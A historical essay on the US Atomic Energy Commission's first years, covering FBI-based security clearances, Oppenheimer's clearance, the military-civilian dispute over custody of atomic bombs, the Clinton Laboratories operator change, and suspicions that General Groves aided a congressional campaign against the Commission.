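An applicant first filled in a personnel security questionnaire. At one contractor in 1949, he also gave his fingerprints, signed a statement acknowledging his security duties and completed a form containing an extract from the Act. The contractor sent the papers to the Commission's local security office. The FBI then investigated the applicant's background and reported to the Commission.

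If the Commission's staff found nothing in the report that counted against the person, he could be cleared. Otherwise, the case usually went to a special security board of Commission officials. The hardest cases reached Lilienthal and the other commissioners, and many of these involved people the Commission had inherited from the Army.

Evaluating a report was difficult even when everything in it was true. Suppose the FBI reported that a chemist had gone to meetings of a Communist-led organisation in 1938. An evaluator would want to know how the FBI had learned this, whether the chemist had joined or only attended, and whether he still saw the people he had met there. An FBI agent could gather most of these facts, but the evaluator would still have to judge whether the chemist was likely to give away secrets nine years later.

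The Commission insisted on making that judgement itself. According to Hewlett and Duncan, J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, was slow to accept this. The Act supported the Commission's position, since it required the FBI to investigate and report and the Commission to decide on access. The Commission also refused to give FBI agents free access to its installations and files.

There were good reasons to separate the investigation from the decision. An investigator who also decides a case has to judge the quality of his own work. If the FBI had decided cases, it would have had to answer for clearing a spy but not for delaying a reactor by excluding an engineer, so it would have had a strong incentive to refuse doubtful people. The Commission had to answer for both. It could also weigh, more easily than an outside agency, how much someone could learn in a particular job.

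The arrangement made the Commission dependent on reports it could not fully check. According to *Notes for Chapter Ten*, the source notes to the history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, the FBI would not tell the Commission where the allegations came from, and Lilienthal objected. His objection was practical as well as moral. If a report contained three statements that a physicist had attended Communist Party meetings, an evaluator who did not know the sources could not tell whether they came from three witnesses or from one informant who had spoken to three agents. Three independent witnesses would be strong evidence, but a single informant might be mistaken or have a grudge.

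The separation was also less complete than the Commission intended. Internal FBI memos described Uanna, who was in charge of the Commission's clearances, as the Bureau's main source of confidential information there.

### How many people the FBI checked

The FBI had far more work than it could finish quickly. The Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that by July 1947 the FBI had investigated some 6,500 applicants for new jobs and about 1,500 people whom the Army had cleared. The program employed 41,513 people at the end of May. Even if only half of them were holdovers who needed a recheck, the FBI had completed about 7 per cent of the rechecks in nearly seven months.

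The work then went much faster. In February 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission reported more than 40,000 full investigations, five times the July total. It did not separate new applicants from people who came from the Manhattan District, so the figure does not show how much of the Army's work the FBI had rechecked by then.

In the summer of 1947 Lilienthal asked two lawyers, Archibald S. Alexander and Robert L. Finley, to examine how the Commission was deciding its cases. They studied its handling of 67 cases that involved derogatory information and concluded that it had done "substantial justice". They thought the staff had taken national security seriously but had tried not to refuse people because of gossip.

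This was a favourable verdict on the procedure, but nobody could test the results. If the Commission wrongly refused someone, an innocent person would be left looking for work and it would have no occasion to discover the mistake, while a wrong clearance might not come to light for years. Alexander and Finley could show that the staff had read the files carefully and reasoned sensibly from them, and no reviewer in 1947 could have shown much more.

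The Commission was expected to process 74,000 clearances during the year, of which 250 (about 0.3 per cent) would involve derogatory information. The total exceeded the workforce, presumably because it included applicants and departing workers.

The estimate of 250 may have been too low. The FBI had finished only about 8,000 investigations by late July, and 67 contested cases would be 0.8 per cent of those. At that rate, 74,000 clearances would produce about 620 contested cases. But the early cases may have been unusual, because the FBI already knew which of the Army's people had derogatory information against them, and it would have been sensible to investigate them first.

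Either figure meant that the Commission would clear more than 99 percent of people without a dispute. For those people, the system depended on the FBI to find any serious problem. It offered little protection against a spy with an unremarkable past or someone who became disloyal after his investigation. The Army's wartime checks had let through the two sergeants who later took bomb documents home as souvenirs, and had missed Soviet spies.

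### Emergency clearances

The Commission used emergency clearances because investigations took time and it needed people at once. It was rebuilding weapon production, expanding Hanford and still filling its own senior posts. A scientist with offers from several universities might not wait months for permission to start. The transitional clause covered only people whom the Manhattan District had already employed or admitted, so the Commission could not use it for newcomers.

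A person with an emergency clearance could learn secrets before the FBI reported on him, and the Commission could not undo that by cancelling his clearance later. An emergency clearance therefore made most sense when the person's work was urgent, he would see few secrets, and the FBI was likely to finish soon.

The security chapters of the Commission's July 1947 and February 1948 reports give the number of investigations but not the number of emergency clearances. The public could therefore read the Commission's view that the FBI's investigations were the most thorough ever made, without learning how many people had started work before the FBI finished investigating them. To judge the practice, Congress needed to know that number, as well as how long each emergency clearance had lasted, what it had covered, and how many of these people the Commission later refused clearance. Hickenlooper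 made emergency clearances one of his charges against the Commission in 1949.

Men recruited for overseas construction work in 1949 needed a clearance based on a full FBI investigation, but the Commission let them leave before the investigation was finished, on a quicker approval known as "P". This approval required only a check of local FBI, police and other records in the Los Angeles area, which usually took a few days. A man with a record in Chicago, for instance, could pass it. When the full reports arrived, they contained considerable derogatory information about men who were already at the site.

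In August 1949 the Commission's security officials began to require a check of names and fingerprints against the FBI's central files in Washington, which usually took at least 30 days. The check was much less thorough than a full investigation, but it closed the most obvious gap, and the Commission could reasonably have required it for any early start from the outset.

The Commission also looked for ways to have fewer people start work before their investigations were finished. On construction sites, it tried to finish ordinary building work before the secret work began, so that fewer builders needed clearances. Its staff also considered matching the depth of an investigation to the sensitivity of the information a person would see. They expected this to reduce the FBI's workload, speed up the investigation of key people and reduce reliance on emergency clearances, whose weaknesses they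 acknowledged. In April 1952, Congress instead moved background investigations of contractors' staff to the Civil Service Commission.

### The last thirteen inherited cases

Since January 1947, the commissioners had put off some of the hardest security cases from the Manhattan District. They began working through them on the afternoon of 29 July, after a difficult meeting with their scientific advisers about the prospects for nuclear power. The first case concerned someone at Brookhaven, where by early June the Commission had already kept an employee suspended for four months while it decided what to do.

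A panel of outside experts recommended clearance in the Brookhaven case but stressed the risks. Until then the commissioners had decided every security case unanimously. This time they voted four to one to accept the panel's advice, and Hewlett and Duncan imply that Strauss cast the dissenting vote.

The remaining cases took up every free moment of the next week or so. The commissioners considered thirteen, clearing three people, refusing six and putting off four for further investigation. They recommended further administrative hearings for three of the six refused.

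They thus refused two-thirds of the people whose cases they decided. These were the most difficult cases left after months of work by the staff and the security boards, so the proportion does not show how often the Army had made mistakes. Hewlett and Duncan do not suggest that any of the six had spied. The Army may have been right to use some of them during the war, when losing a specialist might have delayed the bomb, even if the Commission was right to refuse them in peacetime.

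The delay is harder to defend. A person who was too risky to have access in August had probably been too risky in January. The transitional clause let such people keep their access, although the Commission could suspend them, as it did at Brookhaven. Suspension protected the secrets but punished the employee before anyone had decided the case. With so few cases, the commissioners could have set a deadline of two or three months for each and moved people to work that was not secret while they waited. The delay did harm, though much of it is explained by the commissioners having very few staff and still seeking the Senate's approval until April.

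### Oppenheimer's recheck

Oppenheimer's case shows how the same past could lead to different decisions under different rules. Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance from Bush's civilian agency when Groves chose him to head Los Alamos in February 1943. The project's scientific leaders knew his history in general terms. In the 1930s he had supported several Communist-front organisations and given money to causes the Communist Party backed. His wife, brother and sister-in-law had been Communists. He had never joined the Party himself, according to the National Counterintelligence Center.

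On 29 June 1943 Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer might still have a connection with the Party. Pash said that Groves could replace Oppenheimer as soon as possible or train a deputy who could take over, but he recommended keeping him, telling him plainly that the government knew about his affiliations, and warning him that it would tolerate no leaks. He thought that Oppenheimer would cooperate to protect his reputation and his part in a successful project. Pash also proposed two bodyguards, who would both protect Oppenheimer and watch him.

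Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in July, "irrespective of the information" the security staff held. He wrote that Oppenheimer was absolutely essential. Groves later said his security officers had reported that they could not and would not clear Oppenheimer. He read the original evidence himself rather than rely on their conclusions.

By 1947 Oppenheimer had left Los Alamos and chaired the General Advisory Committee, the panel of scientists that advised the Commission. He still needed access to many of its most important secrets. The transitional clause let him keep that access while the Commission reconsidered his case, so he did not need an emergency clearance.

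The Commission had the case by 12 March 1947, when Wilson, the general manager, wrote a memorandum about it for the files. The FBI's Los Angeles office was still reporting on Oppenheimer on 4 April. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb, Hickenlooper had asked for the files on both Oppenheimer brothers in one of his first acts as chairman of the Joint Committee, but Lilienthal had refused. The Commission changed this policy in April 1948 and began giving the Joint Committee its personnel security files.

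In 1947 Groves also wrote to the Secretary of War to explain why he had cleared Oppenheimer. He said that no agency responsible only for military security would have done so. But he had studied the record carefully and concluded that Oppenheimer was fundamentally loyal and that the project should employ him because of his potential value. The Commission cleared Oppenheimer that year.

Seven years later, when the Commission reopened the case, a lawyer asked Groves whether he would clear Oppenheimer now. The transcript, *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, shows that Groves looked up the word "endanger" in his copy of the 1946 Act before answering. He took it to mean a reasonable presumption that someone might be a danger. He said that a chance of 5 or 10 per cent would be enough, and that the Commission should ignore the person's past achievements and usefulness. Groves said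 that on that reading he would not clear Oppenheimer, mainly because of Oppenheimer's past associations.

The two tests can be written as simple formulas. Let *p* be the chance that a person will do serious harm if he has access, *L* the size of that harm, and *V* the value of his work. Groves's wartime practice amounted to clearing someone if

*V* > *p* × *L*

His reading of the Act amounted to clearing someone only if

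*p* < *t*

where *t* is a low threshold, no higher than about 5 per cent. Suppose that *p* is 10 per cent, *L* is 100 and *V* is 50. The expected harm is 10, so the wartime test favours clearance by a wide margin. The second test rules it out, and would still do so if *V* were 500. Nobody could have measured these quantities for Oppenheimer, but the example shows how Groves could have cleared him in 1943 and refused him in 1954 without changing his mind about the man.

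Groves's reading of the Act was plausible, but the Act did not require it. The Commission had to decide whether giving someone access would endanger "the common defense or security". Losing the person best able to improve the country's weapons could also weaken its defense, so a commissioner could reasonably have considered how useful the person was.

The Commission seems to have done something like this for Edward Condon, the physicist who headed the National Bureau of Standards and a frequent target of the House Un-American Activities Committee. Physics Today's *Condon Cleared* (1948) reports that all five commissioners examined two FBI investigations of him. They found no question about his loyalty and added that clearing him was in the best interests of the atomic energy program. Since they mentioned the program's interests, they probably did not share Groves's later view that the Act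 made usefulness irrelevant.

The change in the law helps explain why Groves's answer in 1954 differed from his decision in 1943, but not why the Commission cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 and refused him in 1954, since the 1946 Act applied both times. In its 1954 decision, the Commission wrote that serious defects of character or dangerous associations could be enough to refuse someone even without disloyalty, and it relied on both against Oppenheimer. By then it had a long hearing transcript as well as the investigators' reports, and most of its members had changed. The phrase "character, associations, and loyalty" was broad enough for two sets of commissioners to reach opposite results.

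### Security, fairness and written criteria

The argument for strictness was that a clearance is a form of trust, and nobody has a right to be trusted with the design of a bomb. A criminal court lets some guilty people go free so that it convicts fewer innocent ones. But one mistaken clearance might give another country years of secret work, and dismissing the person afterwards would not undo that. The commissioners also often had to act on evidence that would not have convinced a jury. If the FBI had revealed its informants at every hearing, it might soon have had none, and the Commission would have had less information about everyone it checked.

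Lilienthal thought that refusing a physicist a clearance was much like giving him a police record, which under the Constitution only an open court could do. He came to dread the days when the Commission had "to play God" on one-sided evidence from FBI detectives.

The Commission's refusal to clear someone was more serious than an ordinary job rejection because the government had a monopoly on atomic plants and secrets. A chemist rejected by one company can usually apply to another, but a reactor designer rejected by the Commission might have had to give up his specialty. Universities might also have wondered what the government knew about him.

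The Act gave most of these people little protection. It guaranteed an administrative review to dismissed employees of the Commission, but the Commission employed only 4,133 people at the end of May 1947, about one in ten of those working on the program. The rest worked for contractors and could not rely on that guarantee if they lost their jobs after being refused clearance. In June the Secretary of War asked the Commission to support a law that would let it and the armed services dismiss people summarily on security grounds. The Commission reluctantly agreed, but insisted on its right to provide a review.

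Fair procedures could also have improved security. The person under suspicion often knew more about the allegation than anyone else involved. He might have shown that the FBI had confused him with someone of the same name, or that he had left an organisation years earlier. His answers could also have revealed a lie. A board that never heard from him decided without this evidence.

Alexander and Finley tried to reconcile the two sides. They called for precise written standards and for an appeal whenever the derogatory information seemed strong enough to justify a refusal. They also wanted applicants to be able to explain or contradict the FBI's information, in writing or at a hearing. They warned that a right to a hearing might go well beyond normal government practice and could expose the FBI's sources. A written summary of the allegations, without the names of informants, would have avoided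 much of that danger, but not all of it, because an allegation about a private conversation can reveal who reported it.

The General Advisory Committee, under Oppenheimer, had already suggested that distinguished jurists review the difficult cases. By the end of 1947 the Commission was setting up a Personnel Security Review Board under Owen J. Roberts, a former Supreme Court justice. The other four members were MIT president Karl Compton, retired diplomat Joseph Grew, and company presidents George Humphrey and H. W. Prentis. The Commission asked the board to provide for administrative reviews and recommend clearer criteria.

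In January 1949, about eighteen months after Alexander and Finley had asked for written standards, the Commission published its criteria for clearances. The six people whom the commissioners refused in the summer of 1947 had no published criteria to answer. The 1949 criteria gave applicants some idea of what would count against them and gave evaluators at different offices a common starting point, but they did not reveal who had accused an applicant. In November 1950 the Commission issued a second set, which listed the kinds of information that evaluators should treat as substantially derogatory and made decisions more uniform between offices.

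## Dividing authority among the Commission, the Army and the contractors

The Commission decided who could have a clearance, but most of the people it cleared worked for the companies and universities that ran its plants and laboratories, or for the Army. Soldiers looked after its bombs under General Leslie Groves, who had run the whole program until December 1946. The Atomic Energy Act made the Commission the legal owner of nearly everything, but who could give orders at a particular laboratory or storage site was much less clear, and the commissioners spent much of their first two years arguing about it.

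### The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project

Some atomic work stayed with the armed services after the transfer. On 29 January 1947 Patterson and James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, set up a joint agency for it, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project. Groves became its chief in February, with Rear Admiral William S. Parsons, who had directed ordnance work at Los Alamos, as his deputy. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Defense's Nuclear Agency, 1947–1997* (2002), the project's original purpose was to train servicemen in nuclear weapons operations. It also stored, maintained and guarded the weapons, so soldiers did much of the physical work of keeping bombs that were legally in the Commission's custody.

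That work required technicians as well as guards. Crews had to store the bombs in pieces, because the batteries ran down and the warmth of the plutonium core would gradually have melted the explosive around it. The initiator, a small device that supplied the neutrons to start the chain reaction, contained polonium, which loses half its strength in about 140 days. The fraction left after *t* days is

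(1/2)^(*t*/140)

so an initiator left on the shelf for a year would have kept only about 16 per cent of its polonium. Someone had to keep testing initiators and replacing them, and the new ones came from a Commission contractor, Monsanto. Even if the services had held every bomb, they would have needed the Commission to keep the bombs working.

The bombs also required trained assembly teams. Civilian teams had done this work during the war but had since broken up. Groves recruited regular Army officers and trained them at Sandia Base, where an engineer battalion had one company for assembling bombs and another for guarding them. At a meeting on 30 April 1947, he said that the battalion had been ready to assemble the high-explosive charges since 15 December 1946. Four weeks before the meeting, the commissioners had told Truman that the training of military assembly crews was incomplete. Both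 statements could have been true, since the explosive charges were only one part of the bomb. The Special Weapons Project formed its first full assembly team in August.

Part of the Los Alamos laboratory also worked at Sandia, under the Commission. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, reported that Groves was insisting that bombs be assembled only at Sandia, and Bradbury thought the request had a "political fragrance". There were practical reasons to assemble bombs in one place, but doing so would also have left the Commission able to assemble its own weapons only at a military base.

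Groves also joined the Military Liaison Committee, because the Act made it the services' only channel to the Commission. Patterson telephoned Lilienthal on Friday 31 January to ask what he thought of the idea. Lilienthal answered that the choice was Patterson's, but that a man who had been in complete charge would now be half-supervising his successors, which would probably cause trouble and might reopen old quarrels. The following Tuesday, General Lewis Brereton, the committee's chairman, told Lilienthal that he had heard of the appointment the day before Patterson's call. Lilienthal doubted that Patterson had known this, but either way Lilienthal's advice seems to have come too late to affect the decision.

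### Who should hold the bombs

In the last weeks of 1946 the Commission won custody of the existing stock of weapon parts, on the understanding that the government would later consider the question of custody on its merits. The Act allowed the President to order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, so the services could get the bombs by persuading Truman, without a new law.

The Commission was not entirely united on custody of the weapons. Brigadier General James McCormack, the Army officer it had chosen as director of military application, saw custody as a practical matter of having reliable weapons when and where the country needed them, while Lilienthal saw it as part of the larger fight over civilian control. McCormack hoped that keeping the discussion practical would steer the commissioners away from the animosities of 1946.

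The services soon raised the question of military control again. On 29 July 1947 the board that had evaluated the Bikini bomb tests presented its draft report at the Pentagon, with Lilienthal, Pike and Strauss present. The board urged the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to reconsider whether the military should control all fissionable material once the Commission had produced it. It also asked whether the services should have a representative on the Commission and control all information about the use of the weapons. These proposals went well beyond the storage of finished bombs and would have reopened much of what Congress had decided a year earlier.

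The military pressed more directly for custody of the bombs in 1948. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's one-page top secret memorandum, *Custody of Atomic Weapons* (1948), dates from 20 March. In reply to the objection that the services lacked the training and facilities, the Military Liaison Committee, as quoted by CrimeReads, said that the technical problems did "not preclude" giving them custody and that they should have it without delay. The Joint Chiefs then wrote to Forrestal, by now Secretary of Defense, that nobody could count on prompt or effective use of the bombs unless the military held them and could prepare them fully.

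Truman heard both sides of the custody dispute in July 1948. According to a record of the meeting published by the National Security Archive, the military cited familiarity with the weapon and the concentration of authority under a unified command. Lilienthal replied that the bomb was not simply another weapon, because it carried the widest international and diplomatic implications, and that the Act touched on the President's constitutional position. He also argued that the Commission could inspect and improve the weapons more efficiently if it kept them. Truman said that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it. He did not decide the custody question at the meeting, but later that month he left custody with the Commission.

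The military's best argument was familiarity. A crew that first handles a real weapon in an emergency will probably be slow and may make mistakes. But the Commission could have let crews practise on real parts without giving up control of them, and could have rehearsed a rapid handover to find out how long it took. The argument for unified command was weak in 1948 because the services had not agreed which of them would command. In March the Air Force proposed taking over the Special Weapons Project. The Navy objected, fearing that it would lose access to the bomb, and the services were still arguing in September.

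Lilienthal's argument also had a gap, because Truman could forbid anyone to use a bomb without his order whether soldiers or civilians held it. Civilian custody added a physical check, since an officer acting without that order would also have needed the cooperation of a separate agency. The value of this check depended on how likely an officer was to try this and how much delay the check would cause in a real war, and neither side had good evidence on this. But the stockpile held only 13 plutonium cores in 1947 and 53 in 1948, so the Commission could keep them in a few places without much inconvenience, and Truman's decision therefore seems reasonable.

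A larger stockpile made the military's case stronger. The Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, a later statement by an acting secretary of defense, objected that the existing arrangement divided responsibility for storing, maintaining and securing the weapons. War plans required specified units to have a certain number of working bombs at certain places, and these requirements changed as forces moved. The department argued that atomic weapons were "not basically different" from others, because each was one part of a system that included aircraft, bases and crews. A commander responsible for every part except the bomb could not guarantee that the system would work. This is a good argument about efficiency, but it does not answer Lilienthal's point that the bomb differed from other weapons in its political consequences.

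The Korean War ended the Commission's monopoly on custody of nuclear weapons in stages. In 1950 Truman allowed the services to hold bomb assemblies without their nuclear cores. This was a sensible compromise, since crews could train with the assemblies and move them closer to where they might use them, while the Commission kept the cores needed for a nuclear explosion. In April 1951 he transferred nine cores to the Air Force. By late 1952 the government had adopted a policy that divided custody of the stockpile between the Commission and the military, and each was to provide storage for the weapons it held.

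### The Army's intelligence files

Truman's transfer order let the Secretary of War ask to keep particular Manhattan District records. The most sensitive records concerned atomic work in other countries. Groves had run his own foreign intelligence section during the war, and the Commission had an interest in the section's findings because the pace of American bomb production depended partly on how quickly the Soviet Union might catch up.

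Early in 1947 the section's staff and working files moved from the Army to the Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA, rather than to the Commission. An agency that watched the Soviet Union as a whole could compare a report about a uranium mine with what it knew about nearby railways or prisoners, which the Commission could not easily have done. But the people best able to judge whether a reported Soviet reactor was plausible worked for the Commission and its contractors. The Commission still had to rely on other agencies for intelligence on the Soviet program, and in April 1947 Strauss was urging the services to do more to detect foreign atomic tests.

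Groves set up the Special Weapons Project in the Manhattan District's old offices in the New War Department Building in Washington, and the Commission had temporary offices in the same building until 22 March. Ordinary papers that should have been transferred could therefore have stayed in the same cabinets unnoticed.

### Government plants and private operators

The Commission also inherited the contractor system from Groves. The government owned the land, the buildings and the fissionable material, and a company or university hired the staff and did the work. At the transfer, General Electric employed about 5,000 people at Hanford, while the government employed fewer than 600, about half of them military. The government's staff at each site administered the contract, maintained security and oversaw the work.

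Congress had allowed the Commission to run everything with its own employees, but the commissioners decided before 1 January to keep the contractors because they had enough problems without rebuilding the whole enterprise. Lilienthal also believed in giving local managers real authority, as he had tried to do at the Tennessee Valley Authority. The Army had spread its work across the country, but Groves set policy in Washington, Nichols made the important administrative decisions at Oak Ridge, and the officers at the other sites had little authority of their own.

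The Commission began to change this in June 1947, when Wilson gave Wilbur Kelley, its manager in New York, the power to appoint his own staff and negotiate contracts worth less than $1 million without asking headquarters. This probably sped up decisions. It also made headquarters more dependent on local managers to report problems, at a time when it had still not found managers for several offices.

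The Commission had less direct control over contractors than over its own employees. It could refuse money or replace a contractor, but replacing the only company that knew how to run Hanford would have put plutonium production at risk. General Electric had agreed to take over Hanford after Groves promised it a new atomic power laboratory at Schenectady. By March 1947 the company expected the laboratory to cost more than $40 million, and it planned only modest work at Hanford, where the reactors were wearing out. On 2 April the Commission limited the laboratory to $20 million and told General Electric to put most of its effort into two new Hanford reactors and a process for recovering the uranium that the existing plants threw away with their waste.

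Groves's promise of a laboratory to General Electric was a reasonable use of the government's control over money, but the Commission could not cancel the laboratory without breaking that promise. An inventory of property would have listed the buildings at Schenectady but probably not the agreement behind them, so the commissioners also needed an account of what the Army had promised its contractors. General Electric's costs at Hanford were still causing the Commission trouble in 1949.

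### Clinton Laboratories changes operators

Monsanto had taken over Clinton Laboratories, the research centre at Oak Ridge, from its wartime operator, the University of Chicago, in the summer of 1946, only months before the Commission replaced the Army. When the physicist John Manley visited in February 1947 for the General Advisory Committee, he found at least three groups trying to set policy. The wartime scientists, led by the physicist Eugene Wigner, wanted to return to basic research and thought government rules were a nuisance. Monsanto's managers and engineers wanted more orderly procedures, which the scientists resented as an attempt to turn them into company men. The officers and civilians who had administered the contract for the Army now did so for the Commission. They had little guidance from Washington and mostly kept applying wartime regulations.

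This arrangement led to dangerous confusion. On March 12, Walter Williams, the Commission's director of production, learned that Clinton scientists were experimenting with a critical mass of uranium-235, an amount large enough to sustain a chain reaction. In August 1946, after an accident in such an experiment had killed a scientist at Los Alamos, Groves had ordered laboratories to submit a written plan and get approval before any more were done. Colonel Walter Leber, Williams's representative at the laboratory, had warned Wigner that the work broke this order. Wigner believed that a recent meeting of laboratory directors had replaced the order.

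Williams had the experiment stopped the next morning. Wigner telephoned him and admitted that the laboratory had been late with its plan, but insisted that Groves's order no longer applied and said he took his orders from Charles A. Thomas, a Monsanto vice-president, not from Leber. Wigner had to give way, and it took him two weeks to get approval.

Williams was right to stop the work while anyone doubted that it was safe. But Wigner's confusion was understandable, because the general who had issued the order no longer ran the program, the colonel enforcing it now served a civilian agency, and Wigner himself worked for a chemical company. The commissioners had told everyone to carry on as before, which left hundreds of Army orders in force, but they had not said which ones mattered. A short list of the safety orders still in force, naming the person who could waive each one, would have taken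 little effort and might have prevented the dispute.

The Commission also had to decide what the Clinton laboratory was for. In late March most of the General Advisory Committee thought that Clinton would not survive even if the government built it up, and wanted to move reactor development to a new central laboratory. Wilson and his research director, James Fisk, thought the main problem was bad management. On 8 April they proposed Clinton as the site for the high-flux reactor, a powerful research reactor that Wigner's group was designing. The commissioners rejected the proposal two days later, after Conant and Oppenheimer objected.

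Monsanto's contract was due to expire in June, which put the company in a strong position. On 6 May it told Wilson that it would not stay without the high-flux reactor. Wilson telephoned Conant, who now agreed that the reactor was worth conceding to keep Monsanto, and the commissioners reversed their decision the same day. When Monsanto's representatives came to Washington on 8 May, they asked to build the reactor at Dayton or St. Louis, where the company had its own facilities. Fisk suspected that they were looking for a way to leave. On 22 May Monsanto withdrew from Clinton, although it was willing to go on making bomb parts at Dayton.

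The Commission now had a large laboratory whose operator was leaving, and it had no replacement. Teeple and Sheehy judged Clinton so harshly in June only partly because of the Army's shabby buildings. A company about to leave has little reason to have its best managers improve a site, and scientists who do not know whether their laboratory will exist next year are unlikely to have high morale.

In July, Fisk favoured bringing back the University of Chicago, partly because many of the scientists had come from there. Conant said he rather hoped the negotiations would fail, because the central laboratory would then still be possible. The Commission did not settle the matter until December, when it chose Carbide, which already ran the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, and decided to concentrate reactor development at Argonne. Carbide took over on 1 March 1948.

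Government ownership limited the damage because Monsanto could not take the reactor or the uranium with it, and most of the staff could stay while the management changed. Carbide's experience with Oak Ridge and its security rules also helped. But more than nine months passed between Monsanto's withdrawal and Carbide's arrival, largely because the Commission tried to choose an operator before deciding what the operator would do. It could have settled the laboratory's purpose first and extended Monsanto's contract for a fixed period in the meantime.

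### The campaign to bring the Army back

While the Commission was losing Monsanto, its opponents in Congress were trying to return the whole program to the Army. Senator Homer Capehart had suggested this during the April debate on Lilienthal's confirmation. Robert Taft, one of the most powerful Republican senators, seemed receptive and said that the Army had to finish the Panama Canal after civilians failed. By June, six bills to undo or reorganise civilian control were before Congress.

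In late May, J. Parnell Thomas, the Republican who chaired the House Un-American Activities Committee, charged in *American* magazine that most of the atomic patents the Army had kept secret during the war were now available to the Russians through the Patent Office. In his *Liberty* article in June, he wrote that the production plants, especially Clinton Laboratories, were "heavily infested" with "Communist suspects", and called on Congress to repeal the Act and return the program to the Army. He relied partly on his February visit to Oak Ridge and what he had apparently learned from personnel files there.

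Williams found it hard to believe that the trouble was a coincidence. He warned Wilson that military and congressional opponents might together soon end the civilian Commission, and urged him to give the key field office jobs to the Commission's own employees. The files Thomas had used were at a site where the Commission still depended heavily on Army officers and former Manhattan District staff, so a leak by someone sympathetic to the Army was plausible, but there was no evidence in this of who it might have been.

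The next setback was Robert Nellor's story in the *New York Sun* on 9 July about a theft at Oak Ridge. Nellor predicted that the affair would rival the Canadian spy case and lead to a "total reorganization" of the program. Hewlett and Duncan suggest that he could have pieced the story together from Thomas's attack on Oak Ridge, scraps of information about the sergeants who had taken documents from Los Alamos, and gossip about the Joint Committee's inspection. If so, he had wrongly placed the Los Alamos theft at Oak Ridge. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that the Joint Committee was considering the six bills.

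Over the next two days an unnamed "high Government official" told reporters he was certain that secret documents were missing at Oak Ridge. He also said that the Los Alamos theft was not the source of the *Sun*'s story. The Commission could not flatly deny that documents were missing at Oak Ridge because it did not have a full inventory.

### Groves's part

By this time Lilienthal suspected that Groves was helping the campaign. Groves had missed the 2 July meeting of the Military Liaison Committee at which the Commission discussed the Los Alamos theft. On the evening of 11 July, one of his officers came to Jones, the Commission's security chief, and Joseph Volpe, one of its lawyers, and demanded to know when the Commission had learned of the theft and why the government had taken so long to prosecute. Volpe, a former assistant to Groves, disliked the officer's tone and asked whether the officer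 had learned anything about missing documents while stationed at Oak Ridge.

Brereton tried to reassure Lilienthal the next morning by saying that Groves was collecting information only because he was about to appear before the Joint Committee. Groves gave the same reason when he asked for a special meeting with the Commission on 14 July, and said that reporters had been calling him about the theft and the missing documents. Lilienthal wondered why a reporter would hold on to news of stolen secrets until a convenient moment instead of telling the FBI. Groves then proposed a joint statement saying that the theft had not disclosed any weapon information. He thought this might stop the press from turning him and the Commission against each other.

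Lilienthal came away convinced that Groves had talked to Thomas and the press. At 5:30 that afternoon the commissioners, with Brereton present, told Patterson that they could no longer work with Groves and that someone else would have to replace him on the Military Liaison Committee. Patterson took this calmly and asked them to wait a few days, until the congressional investigations at Oak Ridge were over.

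Groves's own account shows that reporters had contacted him, but not that he gave them anything. Hewlett and Duncan cite no document or witness showing that he supplied Thomas or Nellor with information, and they do not identify the unnamed official. Groves had a motive, since he had opposed leaving finished bombs in civilian hands and was openly critical of Los Alamos under its new management. But he also had a legitimate reason to ask about a theft that had happened while he was in charge, especially if senators were going to question him about it. The joint statement he proposed would have helped the Commission and also protected his own reputation.

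The information could also have come from other sources, since Thomas had been to Oak Ridge, congressional investigators had inspected the site, and former Manhattan District employees worked throughout the Commission. An inquiry into how Thomas got access to the files in February might have narrowed the possibilities, but Williams never had time to finish one. Lilienthal's suspicion was reasonable, but the evidence for it remained circumstantial. His request to remove Groves did not really depend on the suspicion being correct, because a liaison committee could hardly work if its members and the commissioners did not trust each other.

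The crisis eased on 22 July, when Lilienthal explained the missing documents to the Joint Committee. The six bills did not end civilian control. Groves remained chief of the Special Weapons Project until early 1948.

### Keeping the former holder close

The Commission had to keep many of the Army's people. Manhattan District officers were running its field offices in January 1947, and Hewlett and Duncan judge that the program would have collapsed without them. Until shortly before the General Advisory Committee's February meeting, only Groves and a very few of his staff knew the size of the weapon stockpile and the production rates, and the Commission could not have replaced that knowledge by hiring able outsiders.

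Williams is the best example of how well this could work. He had been a production chief under Groves, retired from the Army as a colonel in 1946 and took a civilian job under Groves as director of field operations. The Commission asked him to stay in that job. In the last three days of February 1947 he dealt with matters ranging from the price of radioisotopes to the hiring of forty guards for Hanford. He understood the Army's system thoroughly but was willing to disagree openly with Groves and Nichols. His loyalty was fairly clear because he had one employer and would be judged by whether its plants kept running.

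Groves was in a much more awkward position. He was a consultant to the Commission, a member of the committee that reviewed its work for the services, and the chief of an agency whose role would grow if the military took over the bombs. As a consultant, he should have told Lilienthal about the weaknesses in the system he had built. But admitting them would have damaged his own record, and any new failure by the Commission strengthened the case for military control. He could have managed these conflicts honestly, but the commissioners could not easily tell whether he was doing so.

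The Commission also lost much of the benefit of having Groves nearby. By his own account in January, Lilienthal was not consulting Groves, though Groves's seat on the Military Liaison Committee still gave him access to the Commission's plans. Some of Groves's objections deserved a hearing. At the 30 April meeting, he alone opposed an immediate start on new reactors at Hanford. He wanted to limit the work to engineering studies until the uranium supply was certain. The Commission was itself worried about running out of ore, so his concern was sensible, even if the condition of the old reactors was a good reason to go ahead.

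Patterson and Lilienthal could have arranged the transfer better. Groves might have spent six months as a paid adviser, answering written questions about promises to contractors, doubtful clearances and the state of the weapons, and Patterson could have chosen someone else for the liaison committee. The Commission would have learned more from Groves and had less reason to fear him. It would still have needed former Army people in its offices, but it could have restricted their access to personnel files and recorded who read them.

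For director of military application, the Commission wanted someone from outside the wartime administration. When it asked the services for candidates, they first proposed only Nichols. The commissioners admired his ability, but they asked for more names and chose McCormack. Nichols still succeeded Groves at the Special Weapons Project in 1948, although Lilienthal had opposed his appointment. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Truman called Lilienthal and Nichols to the White House on 11 March and told them, "I know you two hate each other's guts". He then directed that the Commission's main objective be to develop and produce atomic weapons.

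## Soviet spies before, during and after the transfer

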